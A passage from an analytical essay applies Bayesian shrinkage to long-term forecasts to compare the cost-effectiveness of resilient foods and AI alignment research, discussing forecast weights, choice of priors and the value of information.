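Bernard assumed a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of 0.054, which is how much the true long-term effects varied in the trials. The weight on a forecast t years ahead is then:

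weight = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.0009 × t ÷ 0.054)

The weight falls to about three quarters after 20 years and to half after 60. With unrounded inputs, it reaches 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. Under other assumptions about how fast the error grows, the 10% point comes anywhere from 68 to 13,276 years ahead, according to the results in Bernard's EA Forum post. (The post's introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years for the 10% and 1% points, which contradicts its own results.)

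Bernard calls it a "heroic assumption" that a trend seen over 20 years continues indefinitely. He also holds the prior's variance constant. If that variance grows with distance into the future as fast as the forecast error does, the weight on the forecast never falls. The trials measured programmes meant to help people steadily over time, whereas work on existential risk tries to get humanity through a particular danger.

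Giving the year 10,000 very little weight lowers only the value of the future, which cancels out when comparing resilience with alignment research. The ranking changes only if one option's effect on existential risk depends on a longer forecast than the other's.

Resilience may well depend on the longer forecast, because it could take centuries to become clear how well civilization had recovered from a nuclear war, whereas the forecast for an AI existential catastrophe can stop when the catastrophe happens. If the food estimate depends on the state of the world 200 years from now, Bernard's formula gives it a weight of about a quarter. If alignment research keeps its full weight, food's average advantage in the survey version falls from 20-fold to about 5-fold. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest modelling effects over less than 1,000 years to avoid some of this uncertainty.

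However, the formula assumes that a forecast zero years ahead has no error. Nobody could say within a factor of ten how much last year's alignment research has reduced risk, so a correction based only on the forecast's time horizon lowers the estimate for alignment research too little.

### Which side the correction favours

Shrinkage makes alignment research look better relative to resilient foods than the published figures do. The alignment estimate is already close to the assumed prior, so it hardly moves, while the estimate for resilient foods falls a long way. Any prior median between the two estimates narrows the gap, but it can't reverse their order if it is the same for both.

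The case for resilience is that researchers can observe some of its inputs, such as stored food, harvest failures and the output of a pilot plant. No comparable data exist on the share of AI risk that doubling alignment work would avert. If better evidence means smaller errors, the formula should give the resilience estimate more weight.

In the survey version the formula does the opposite, giving resilient foods a weight of 0.185 and alignment research 0.22, because the resilience interval is wider. Much of that width comes from the long-term loss after a catastrophe, which nobody has observed. If researchers measured every other input for nuclear war exactly and the median stayed the same, the variance would fall to about 1.9, and at σ0 = 1 the gap would rise only from 2.6-fold to 5-fold. The expert version gets a higher weight partly because Sandberg confined the same loss to between 5%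 and 10%, and the formula gives more weight to a narrower range whether or not any evidence supports it.

People may also reasonably use different priors for the two causes. Karnofsky reports that the more GiveWell investigated a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unjustified optimism it found, which could support a low prior for an untested emergency programme. Someone who thinks AI is by far the largest danger might set a higher prior for alignment research. At σ0 = 1, the survey result reverses if the prior median for resilient foods is just over three times lower than the one for alignment research. At a σ0 of one order of magnitude, the prior median for resilient foods would have to be about 420 times lower.

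Resilience has a clearer advantage in what a donor can learn next, because its inputs can be observed. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest treating early spending partly as a way to find out whether more is justified. A trial conversion of one fish-feed plant would show within a few years how quickly it could make human food and at what cost. Alignment researchers can test their methods on present systems much sooner, but they still have to guess whether the results will apply to systems far more capable than people.
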